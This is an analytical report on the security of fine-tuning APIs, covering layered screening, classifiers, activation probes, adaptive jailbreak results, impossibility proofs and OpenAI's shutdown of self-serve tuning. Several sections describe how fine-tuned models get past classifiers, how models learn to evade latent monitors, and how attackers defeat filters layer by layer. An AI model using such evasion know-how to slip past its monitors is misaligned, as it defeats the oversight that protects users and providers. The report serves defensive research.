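To get a harmful model from a fine-tuning API, an attacker has to open an account, upload a file that passes screening, train a model that passes the audit and release tests, and then use it under live monitoring. Because the same dataset has to get through all of this, a change that helps with one check can hurt with another. For instance, the disguise that got Halawi's data past upload screening made the later conversations look suspicious.

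An attacker also needs the finished model to be capable enough to be useful, and evading defences often makes it less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two disguises of the kind attackers use. An attacker without scientific training would have trouble telling which answers were wrong.

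Suppose three layers each stop 80% of attacks. The share that gets through is

P(pass all) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2 | pass 1) × P(pass 3 | pass 1 and 2).

If three layers each miss 20% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get through. If a single trick accounts for every failure, any attack that passes the first layer also passes the others, and 20% get through. Layers designed to cover each other's gaps could let through less than 0.8%, because they might have no failures in common.

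So each layer should be judged by its detection rate on attacks that got past the earlier ones. Egler's study comes close to measuring this for one pair of layers, because the auditing agent's 56.2% detection rate is mostly for attacks that OpenAI's moderation tool missed. The agent therefore adds real protection to an upload screen, though less than a layer that stops 80%.

### Why layers fail together

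Even a few shared failures undo most of the benefit. Suppose a share s of attacks beats every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If each of n layers still stops 80% of attacks overall, the share that gets through is

s + (1 − s)rⁿ, where r = (0.2 − s)/(1 − s).

| Attacks that beat every layer | Get through three layers | Get through six layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.006% |
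| 1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

If one attack in 20 gets past every layer, doubling the number of layers makes almost no difference. Even the 20% in the last row is an upper limit only while each layer keeps stopping 80% of attacks. Once attackers learn which trick works, more of them will use it, and every layer's detection rate will fall.

Layers tend to fail together when they examine the same thing. An upload screen, an auditor that reads the training file and a filter on the model's replies all examine text, and they may use similar language models with the same definition of harm. The attack that Davies and colleagues described gets past both an upload screen and a live filter because every item looks harmless on its own.

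Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap on about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous information from a model. They compared two text classifiers with an activation probe, which reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. The correlation between the probe's scores and a text classifier's was weaker than the correlation between the two text classifiers' scores, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

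A provider can measure how often its layers fail together only by running the same attacks through all of them. If none of n attacks gets through, the true rate of joint failure is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is under 0.8% takes about 375 attacks. The average job in Egler's study cost $120, so training the models would cost $45,000. Finding 375 attacks that really differ from each other would be harder.

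### What live safeguards have achieved

The most thoroughly tested layers protect models from users who can only write prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Both learn from examples that a language model writes based on a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The reply classifier checks the text as the model produces it and can stop an answer partway through.

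Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One apparent exception relied on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had raised an alarm.

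That early version also refused many innocent requests. With a later version, which covered chemical weapons, the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Anthropic's ordinary traffic than it did without classifiers, and used 23.7% more computation. The later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the early version, so they don't apply to the one with these small increases in refusals and computation.

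In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that worked because the reply classifier couldn't see the prompt. They replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together, then took two steps to reduce the computation the system needs. The table counts serious breaks, meaning attacks that got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight questions.

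| System | Computing cost compared with the old pair | Serious breaks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

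Testers attacked the last system for about 1,736 hours, and none of them got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. It refused one request in 2,000 during a month of ordinary traffic. The savings are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the last system were no more secure than the first, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 breaks, with a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort, although the paid testers had found none.

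The last two systems are cascades, in which a first check that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive second check examines. In the last one, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the classifier. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, each of the three layers could block an attack on its own. A cascade can't catch what its first stage misses, because an attack that the probe scores low never reaches the classifier. The designers compensate by making the first stage very sensitive. Independent layers catch more, but their false alarms add up. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of customers could together block almost 3%.

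### What activation probes add

*Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that text classifiers alone are not enough when an attacker can fine-tune the model. A fine-tuned model could get past Anthropic's classifiers while losing less than 5% of its ability. Activation probes could still detect the harmful content, which is the more useful result for a provider.

For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. If h is such a list, a simple probe calculates

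score = w · h + b,

where w and b are fixed numbers learned from harmful and harmless examples. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

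Sel and colleagues trained probes on ordinary text about biological dangers and harmless subjects, then tested them on disguised text. They report the AUC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, where chance is 0.5. The AUC was between 0.27 and 0.46 in the original models, which couldn't decode the disguise, and between 0.97 and 0.99 in models that had learned it. A model has to decode a question to give a useful answer, and the probe detects the decoded meaning. The provider therefore has to run the probe on the tuned model rather than the original.

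A probe with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 can still miss many harmful examples. If the scores for harmful and harmless examples followed normal distributions with the same spread, the probe would catch between 63% and 83% of harmful examples at a 1% false positive rate. Sel and colleagues don't report false positive rates, and their test covers only one dangerous subject. Still, an attack usually takes many messages, so the probe has many chances to detect it.

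*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes similar probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model used as the classifier. Consulting the language model on the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure gave a lower error rate than either alone. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the team had to redesign them. A fine-tuning provider should expect similar trouble, because every customer changes both the model and the kind of text it handles.

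### How probes hold up under attack

Sel and colleagues tried several ways of training a model to evade their probes, and none made a meaningful difference. Researchers with more control over training have been much better at evading probes. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for giving harmful answers that a probe failed to flag. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of harmful answers the probe missed depended on how it combined its scores for individual tokens.

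| How the probe combines token scores | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 75% | 82% |
| Highest single score | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Learned weighting | 1% | 1.8% |

Averaging probably fails because a model can dilute a few revealing tokens with many harmless ones. Gupta and Jenner also found that the models changed their internal activity, and that a model trained against one averaging probe could evade a newly trained one. We can infer little about the probe from the low figure for Llama 3 with learned weighting, because that model's answers had become almost useless. The Qwen model kept giving detailed harmful answers, and the probe caught nearly all of them.

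Keeping the probe secret may not be enough. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), a model learned to evade probes for harmless topics and could then evade safety probes not used in its training. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to hide its internal activity cut a probe's detection rate from 99.8% to 4.0%, at a 1% false positive rate. Retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model's normal activity raised detection to only 14.6%. Retraining it on examples of the evasion raised detection to 98.6%, but a defender would first need another way to catch the model hiding something.

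A customer on a fine-tuning API has less access than these researchers, since even the grader in a reinforcement job has no access to the provider's probe. The experiments therefore show that models can learn to evade probes, but not that a customer could teach them to do so by uploading data. Sel's failed attempts suggest that this is hard, although they come from only one group. The provider should avoid telling customers when a probe has raised an alarm, since that would give them some of the feedback that made the training in Gupta's experiments work.

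### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences against attackers who tailored their methods to each one. The defences included special instructions to the model, training against known attacks, separate filters and hidden tests that attackers weren't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. In a competition with over 500 participants, people broke every defence they faced.

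Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters at once. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

These results may not conflict with Anthropic's single serious break in 198,000 attempts, because the two studies measured different things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests the automated attacker also saw the filter's confidence score. Anthropic's testers had to find one method that worked on most of eight difficult questions, and Anthropic counted their failed attempts. Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were also small models, probably much weaker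 than Anthropic's classifiers. Neither study let the attacker fine-tune the protected model.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested layered defences directly by placing one filter on an open-weight model's prompts and another on its replies. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, the most effective existing attack never succeeded. When the researchers developed an attack against each component in turn and combined the results, 71% of requests succeeded. An attack they developed on a different system, without interacting with the target, succeeded 33% of the time. These attacks succeeded even though the researchers had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a business could normally tolerate.

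The attacker in the 71% test could see which layer had blocked each request, and so could work on the layers one at a time. If an attempt has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent layers, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs 125 attempts on average, while one who can work on each layer separately and keep what works needs about 15.

Fine-tuning services often reveal where a job failed, as OpenAI's and Microsoft's do, which can help an attacker fix the data. But changing the data to pass the audit may make it fail the upload screen again. This difficulty protects the provider most if the layers examine different things and the attacker can't tell whether the audit or a release test rejected the job.

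### Two theoretical limits

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no efficient prompt filter can catch every dangerous prompt. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, the solver must square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The person who chose N knows its factors and can use them to take a shortcut.

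The attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that must run much faster than the model can't solve it, and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that these puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The proof also needs a model built to solve hidden puzzles and follow the instructions inside them, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived.

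In a second version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the filter fails even if it has more computing time than the model. This seems closer to fine-tuning, where a customer could try to teach the model a secret. But training examples alone may not be enough to teach the model to use the key, since Kaneko's models never learned the hard secret rule from examples.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters on replies, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a complicated business plan with a damaging side effect. None of these results covers a defender who uses the model's weights and internal activity. The practical lesson for the provider of a fine-tuning API is to include at least one layer of defence that uses the model's internals.

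Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study how much harmful output remains as a filter works harder. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers rarer but never impossible. If P is the original model and P′ the trained one, then

P(y | x) > 0 implies P′(y | x) > 0

for every prompt x and answer y. The filter may query the model at most q times per prompt before it chooses an answer. They argue that for each q, some positive share of answers will remain harmful whatever the filter does.

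The argument holds only if the filter must return one of the model's answers, since a filter that could refuse them all would reduce the share to zero. Even if the minimum share is positive for each q, it could shrink towards zero as q grows. If each answer independently had a 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 candidates would be harmful for fewer than one in a million prompts, and a perfect filter would pick a safe answer for the rest.

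The experiments found much more harm than that. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. In one with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm levels off above zero, although the larger model was still improving at 64 queries. Harm probably levelled off because the filters were poor at recognising it, as the ones used for these figures scored answers mainly by keywords. The researchers also used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful in the results, so some of the remaining harm may be mislabelled. The study is better evidence that repeating a weak check has diminishing returns than that every filter has a fixed minimum.

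### Why a worst case doesn't determine the average cost

An impossibility proof shows that some attack exists against some model, but not how long a real attacker would need to find one against a particular service, or how many attackers would give up first. A provider that claims only that attacks take more effort than they are worth therefore has to measure that effort.

Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of such a cost for prompts. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one serious break, which at $50 an hour comes to about $87,000. The tester who found it needed only 30 hours, but nobody could have known beforehand who would succeed. No comparable figure exists for attackers who can fine-tune the model, but Sel's result suggests the cost would be much lower if text classifiers were the only defence.

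An average can also hide large differences between attackers. Suppose 950 unskilled people and 50 experts attack a service. Assume that 0.8% of the unskilled attackers succeed, as with three independent layers, and 71% of the experts do, as in McKenzie's test. About 43 of the 1,000 then get through. The layers have stopped 96% of the attackers, but about 36 of the 43 who succeed are experts, who may be able to do the most damage. The average effort needed for an attack also falls once someone publishes a working method, because others can copy it instead of finding their own. Any measurement of that effort is therefore valid only until the next good attack becomes public, so the provider has to keep testing.

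## What is gained by restricting who may fine-tune, and how?

A provider that can't catch every malicious job can accept fewer jobs, or give customers less control over what the model learns. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service altogether, and Microsoft mostly limits tuning of OpenAI's models to existing and invited customers. Admitting only trusted customers keeps out most strangers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who works for a trusted customer or takes over its account. Trusted customers can also damage a model's safeguards by mistake.

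### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to customers in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page now has a timetable for ending the service.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't create jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't create jobs either |
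| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI promised in May that tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. In October, it set a January retirement date for the last four base models, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the tuning deadline can use the result for little more than a week.

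The page gives no reason for ending fine-tuning, but *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses need fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention security.

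Prompting doesn't replace fine-tuning for everyone. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 to play a character says in the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to keep the character's personality consistent. Such customers could move to a host like Crusoe, which tunes open-weight models and gives customers the weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026).

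The timetable covers only self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI announced in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that it was expanding its custom models programme. The timetable doesn't mention that programme, so some large customers may still be able to arrange tuning privately.

### What providers still sell

Microsoft is offering fine-tuning of OpenAI's older models for longer than OpenAI is. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that Microsoft would be the only provider of fine-tuning for those two models from April, and that new customers had until 31 March to start.

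Under the schedule that Microsoft had published by June, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the tuned models until October 2027. Other customers can train a model only until Microsoft retires its base version, and the schedule put those retirements between 1 and 16 October 2026. If Microsoft kept to it, the only closed OpenAI model that new customers can now tune there is GPT-5, and only by invitation. Microsoft released GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning in May 2026, and customers have to ask their Microsoft account team for access.

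OpenAI's strongest models have been missing from these services. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed no closed model newer than GPT-5 in May 2026, although the company had been selling access to GPT-5.5 since April. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) shows that Microsoft was also selling GPT-6 Astra for ordinary use by October, but the company's tuning guides from May and June go no further than GPT-5. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add new models to its own tuning service before the service closes.

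Customers who fine-tuned Microsoft's GPT-4 models couldn't change the thresholds for the tests on training data and finished models, even if they had changed their other content filters. Customers also can't avoid the release tests by pausing a job early, because Microsoft tests the partly trained model before they can deploy it.

Sawers wrote in May that Google still sold tuning of its Gemini models and that Amazon still sold tuning of Anthropic's Claude, but he didn't say which versions. Of the two, only Amazon's service screened uploads when Murphy and colleagues tested them for their 2025 paper. Either company may have changed its terms or checks since then.

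Microsoft is also expanding the tuning of its own models. According to The Decoder's *Build 2026*, developers can tune the weights of Microsoft's MAI family, which includes a reasoning model about as capable as the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2.

### What each restriction stops

A provider that wants to keep selling fine-tuning can restrict the customers, the models, the training or the terms of use.

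| Restriction | Who it mainly stops | Who remains | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved customers only | Strangers with disposable accounts | Account thieves, and insiders at approved customers | Access, especially for individuals and small firms |
| Older or smaller models only | People who want a highly capable harmful model | People who plant backdoors, or need only modest help | The best performance |
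| Set tasks or rewards | People who want harmful free text | People who corrupt the permitted task | Control over style and open-ended writing |
| Provider-written data | People whose attack depends on their exact examples | People who can steer what the provider writes | Detail found only in their own records |
| Contracts with inspection rights | Firms with money or a reputation to lose | Account thieves, and anyone the courts can't reach | Confidentiality |

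### Approving customers

Vetting makes a lost account harder to replace and reduces the number of attackers who reach the other checks. But it also makes alarms from those checks less reliable.

In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious. If vetting turned away nine of those and a fifth of the honest jobs, the expected number of malicious jobs getting past Egler's auditor would fall from about 4.4 to 0.4. But the auditor would still flag about 80 honest jobs, so only 0.7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 5.3% without vetting. With so many false alarms, reviewers might become too quick to clear a trusted customer, which would help anyone who had stolen that customer's account.

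A short list of customers is also much easier to protect than a long one. Suppose thieves take over 0.5% of approved accounts each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. A programme with 2,000 customers should then expect ten stolen accounts a year, while one with 20 has about a 10% chance of any. A provider with 20 customers could phone the customer whenever an account submits an unusual job. OpenAI's 60-day rule, whatever its purpose, has a similar benefit, because a thief who takes over a neglected account can't use it to train a new model.

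An insider already has a valid account, so the customer's own controls matter more. By default, Microsoft lets ordinary project members train models but allows only owners to deploy them. A malicious employee would therefore need a colleague's approval, unless the organisation had given one person both permissions. But a colleague who sees that a model passed its tests would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, whether the employee planted it or a contractor slipped bad examples into the data without the employee's knowledge.

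An invitation-only programme might still serve much of the remaining demand. In a post that Sawers quotes, Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, wrote that a few companies with specialist teams are training models more than ever, while most others now work on prompts and tools. Companies of that size are fairly easy to vet. Individuals and small firms have less evidence to show a provider, even when their purpose is harmless.

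### Giving customers less control

Offering only older or smaller models makes a successful attack less valuable, though attackers can still try. In the earlier calculation, a provider with Egler's detector had to make each rejection cost about $7,600 to deter an attacker who valued a working model at $10,000. If a weaker model is worth only $1,000 to that attacker, a loss of about $600 per rejection is enough. This doesn't help much against backdoors, because the damage they do depends on where a customer uses the model, and a small model that screens loan applications can do as much harm in that role as a large one.

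If honest customers can fine-tune only smaller or older models, how much they lose depends on the task. A small model may be good enough to sort documents, but not to help with difficult research. Providers also retire older models sooner, so customers have to repeat the training more often.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer doesn't write the answers but can still have a great deal of control through the grader, which scores the answers. Microsoft accepts graders that compare an answer with a reference text, language models that follow the customer's grading instructions, and programs of up to 256 kilobytes. It has also been testing graders that run on the customer's own server. The provider would see only the scores from such a grader, so the customer could reward behaviour according to a rule that the provider never sees.

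Microsoft's tuning service for its own models also uses rewards, and The Decoder reports that the company considers records of an organisation's actual work the most valuable training data. Those records could contain almost anything, so this isn't a narrow form of tuning either.

A provider would have to write the graders itself and limit what the finished model can output to narrow the service substantially. If it offered only classifiers that answer with one of 20 labels, each reply could carry at most log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, so an attacker would need hundreds of replies to extract a page of instructions. The provider would have to enforce this limit on every reply, because a model trained on labels can still write other text. An attacker could still train the classifier to give the wrong label whenever a trigger appears. Customers who want a particular writing style couldn't use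 the service.

Alternatively, the customer could describe the task and let the provider write the examples. Microsoft already has a tool that generates training data, although customers may upload their own instead. If the provider wrote the data, an attacker could not choose the exact examples, which attacks like the one by Davies and colleagues rely on, and a contractor would have no file to poison. An attacker could still try to steer the provider through the task description or any documents supplied with it. It is unclear how well this would work. Honest customers would lose the unusual cases and specialist practices in their own records, which may be what they wanted the model to learn.

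### Contracts and inspections

A contract could let the provider keep training files in case of an incident, ask who prepared them and examine how the customer uses the model. It would also deter misuse by firms that a court could force to pay damages. But a thief using a stolen account never agreed to the contract, and it may not deter an insider willing to break the law.

Inspection rights would conflict with the privacy that some customers pay for. Microsoft, for instance, runs its safety evaluations in private workspaces. A hospital or law firm might not be allowed to accept less privacy. The provider could offer such customers a narrower service, or let an independent inspector examine the data on the customer's premises.

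### What outside researchers lose

Much of the public evidence about these services comes from people who used them as customers, including Qi and colleagues (2023) and Egler and colleagues (2025). When a provider closes its service, outsiders can no longer check whether its defences have improved.

OpenAI's rules are particularly awkward for researchers. In May, groups that had never fine-tuned a model lost the chance to start. A group that published a study in 2025 and then moved on to other work would have lost access in July, because it hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Researchers can still experiment on open-weight models, but they can't test a provider's private screening or account checks that way.

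Approval may not be enough for researchers either, since testing a defence means submitting jobs that look malicious. Suspending accounts for such jobs would shut out the provider's most useful testers. The provider could instead give outside researchers separate accounts, keep their tuned models away from other users and agree in advance that they may publish. Attackers would want to steal these accounts because they would be exempt from ordinary bans, but the provider could watch them closely because there would be few of them.

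### Does the withdrawal show that the service can't be secured?

OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that fine-tuning can't be secured, because there are good commercial explanations for it. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to make but hard to maintain because the work must be redone for each new base model. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) points out that large AI companies increasingly train their models for a few uses and for their own surrounding software, which leaves less room for customers to adapt them.

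Customers have guessed at OpenAI's reasons. One in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* wonders whether OpenAI wants to save money, and another in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspects a shortage of computing power. Neither claims to have inside knowledge.

The timing also makes an urgent security problem a less likely explanation. OpenAI gave active customers eight more months to train models, and Microsoft released GPT-5 tuning to invited customers in the same month as OpenAI's announcement. If either company had thought fine-tuning was too dangerous to offer, it would probably have acted faster.

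Some details fit a security motive and other motives equally well. OpenAI cut off new customers first and inactive ones next, which would reduce the risk from unknown and stolen accounts, but companies also commonly retire products this way. OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It doesn't say whether that exception applied.

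The cost of security may still have affected the decision. A provider has to recheck its probes, thresholds and release tests for each new base model, and much of that work costs the same however many customers there are. If this fixed cost were $1 million per model, it would add $100 to the price of each job if there were 10,000 jobs, but $1,000 if there were 1,000. So when demand falls, a provider might drop a service that it could have secured. OpenAI hasn't said that it reasoned this way.

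Microsoft's invitation-only access to GPT-5 fine-tuning is equally hard to interpret. Its guide doesn't say whether it limits access for security, to save computing power, or because customers need help with reinforcement fine-tuning. A security motive would be clearer if a provider had spare computing power and plenty of paying customers but still refused to let strangers fine-tune its best model.

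## Do API safeguards matter if open-weight models can be fine-tuned freely?

Safeguards on a fine-tuning API can prevent a lot of misuse if the closed model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has, but they prevent little otherwise. The closed models that OpenAI and Microsoft have recently let customers tune are no more capable overall than the best open ones, so sceptics currently have a good case that safeguards do little to prevent misuse. Their argument doesn't apply to backdoors, because the victims, rather than the attacker, choose which model to trust.

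### The sceptic's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones.
2. Anyone who has the weights can train away the safeguards.
3. A rational attacker takes the easiest route to a harmful model.
4. Safeguards on a fine-tuning API therefore only send attackers to open-weight models, and prevent little harm.

If open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones, API safeguards don't matter only if the open models are capable enough for the harm in question and most people who would attempt it would find fine-tuning them easier than getting around the safeguards.

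### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), it took the best open model available on each day from January to late May and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, open models were four months behind, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

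This method favors open models. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the resampled versions of the data. If Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher central estimate, the gap would be six months. Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Companies with closed models don't always release their best ones, and open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

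The gap between open and closed models may be different in a dangerous subject than it is on average across many subjects. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two open models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

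AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later evidence suggests they didn't do so quickly. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). In October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch's findings page *Open-weight models*. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap has grown since July.

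These figures all compare open models with the best closed ones, but companies don't let customers tune every model they sell. Among the models that OpenAI and Microsoft have let customers tune, GPT-4.1 scores 137.6, o4-mini 146.9 and GPT-5 150.0 in Epoch's data from May. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April, scores 151.6, which is best treated as level with GPT-5 because their margins of error overlap a lot. GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead at 158.2, but neither company has listed it for tuning. The sceptic's first premise therefore holds for these two companies' tunable models. It may be weaker for the Claude and Gemini models that Amazon and Google let customers tune, depending on which versions they offer.

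### When a few months matter

The importance of the 8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 depends on which dangerous tasks fall within it, and there could be serious ones or none. Suppose a dangerous task required a score of 155. GPT-5.5 could do it and Kimi K2.6 couldn't, so a service that let anyone tune GPT-5.5 would give attackers a new ability. If the task required 145, both models could do it, and if it required 165, neither could. This example is simplified, because real abilities don't appear all at once at a single score, and nobody has worked out which scores correspond to which dangers.

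The value of a delay also depends on how fast defenders can use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose defenders need D months to protect themselves against a new ability, and open models gain it g months after closed ones. If the safeguards on the closed model hold, attackers have only

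max(0, D − g)

months in which to use the ability, instead of D. With a gap of six months, a flaw that takes three months to fix everywhere is gone before open models can exploit it. If a hospital needs three years to replace vulnerable equipment, the same gap shortens the dangerous period only from 36 months to 30.

### Can safeguards survive in released weights?

Zloczower and colleagues, who found that six hardening methods all weakened under longer training, trace the problem to what such methods optimise. Many of the fifteen they examined make the worst result within a limited range as good as possible, by minimising

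max L(θ + δ), over all δ in Δ.

Here θ is the released weights, L is low when the model is both safe and useful, and Δ is a limited set of changes to the weights or to the model's internal activity. The model then stays fairly safe under any change in Δ, but someone who has the weights can keep training until the change is outside Δ, where the method gives no guarantee.

Other methods simulate a short attack and train the model to be safe after it, which leaves longer attacks uncovered. Some scramble the model's internal representation of harmful material as it exists before release. The rest make the model lose general ability as it learns harmful material, so that an attacker ends up with a useless model, but nothing maintains that link once the weights are public. The attacker decides how long to train after the defender has committed to a method and released the model.

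In the tests by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually during the first pass through the data. The rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Some attacks also made the model less useful to an attacker. One hardened version of Qwen3 lost 44% of its score on general ability as it became more harmful. Each setting had only one run, and the longest attack was three passes, so the results don't show whether the most resistant model would have resisted a longer attack.

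Other independent tests support their conclusion. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

Attackers may not need to remove safeguards at all. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests of open models, and it easily got past the few refusals it met. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. The second premise therefore looks sound for cyberattacks.

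### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The second premise is weaker if the model never learned the dangerous material, because an attacker then has no hidden ability to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. A keyword list flagged documents that might concern dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed all of them, about 8% of the main collection. The other filter used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

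The filtered models did poorly on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves, but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text quickly undid a rival method but didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge, so an honest fine-tuning customer is unlikely to bring it back by accident.

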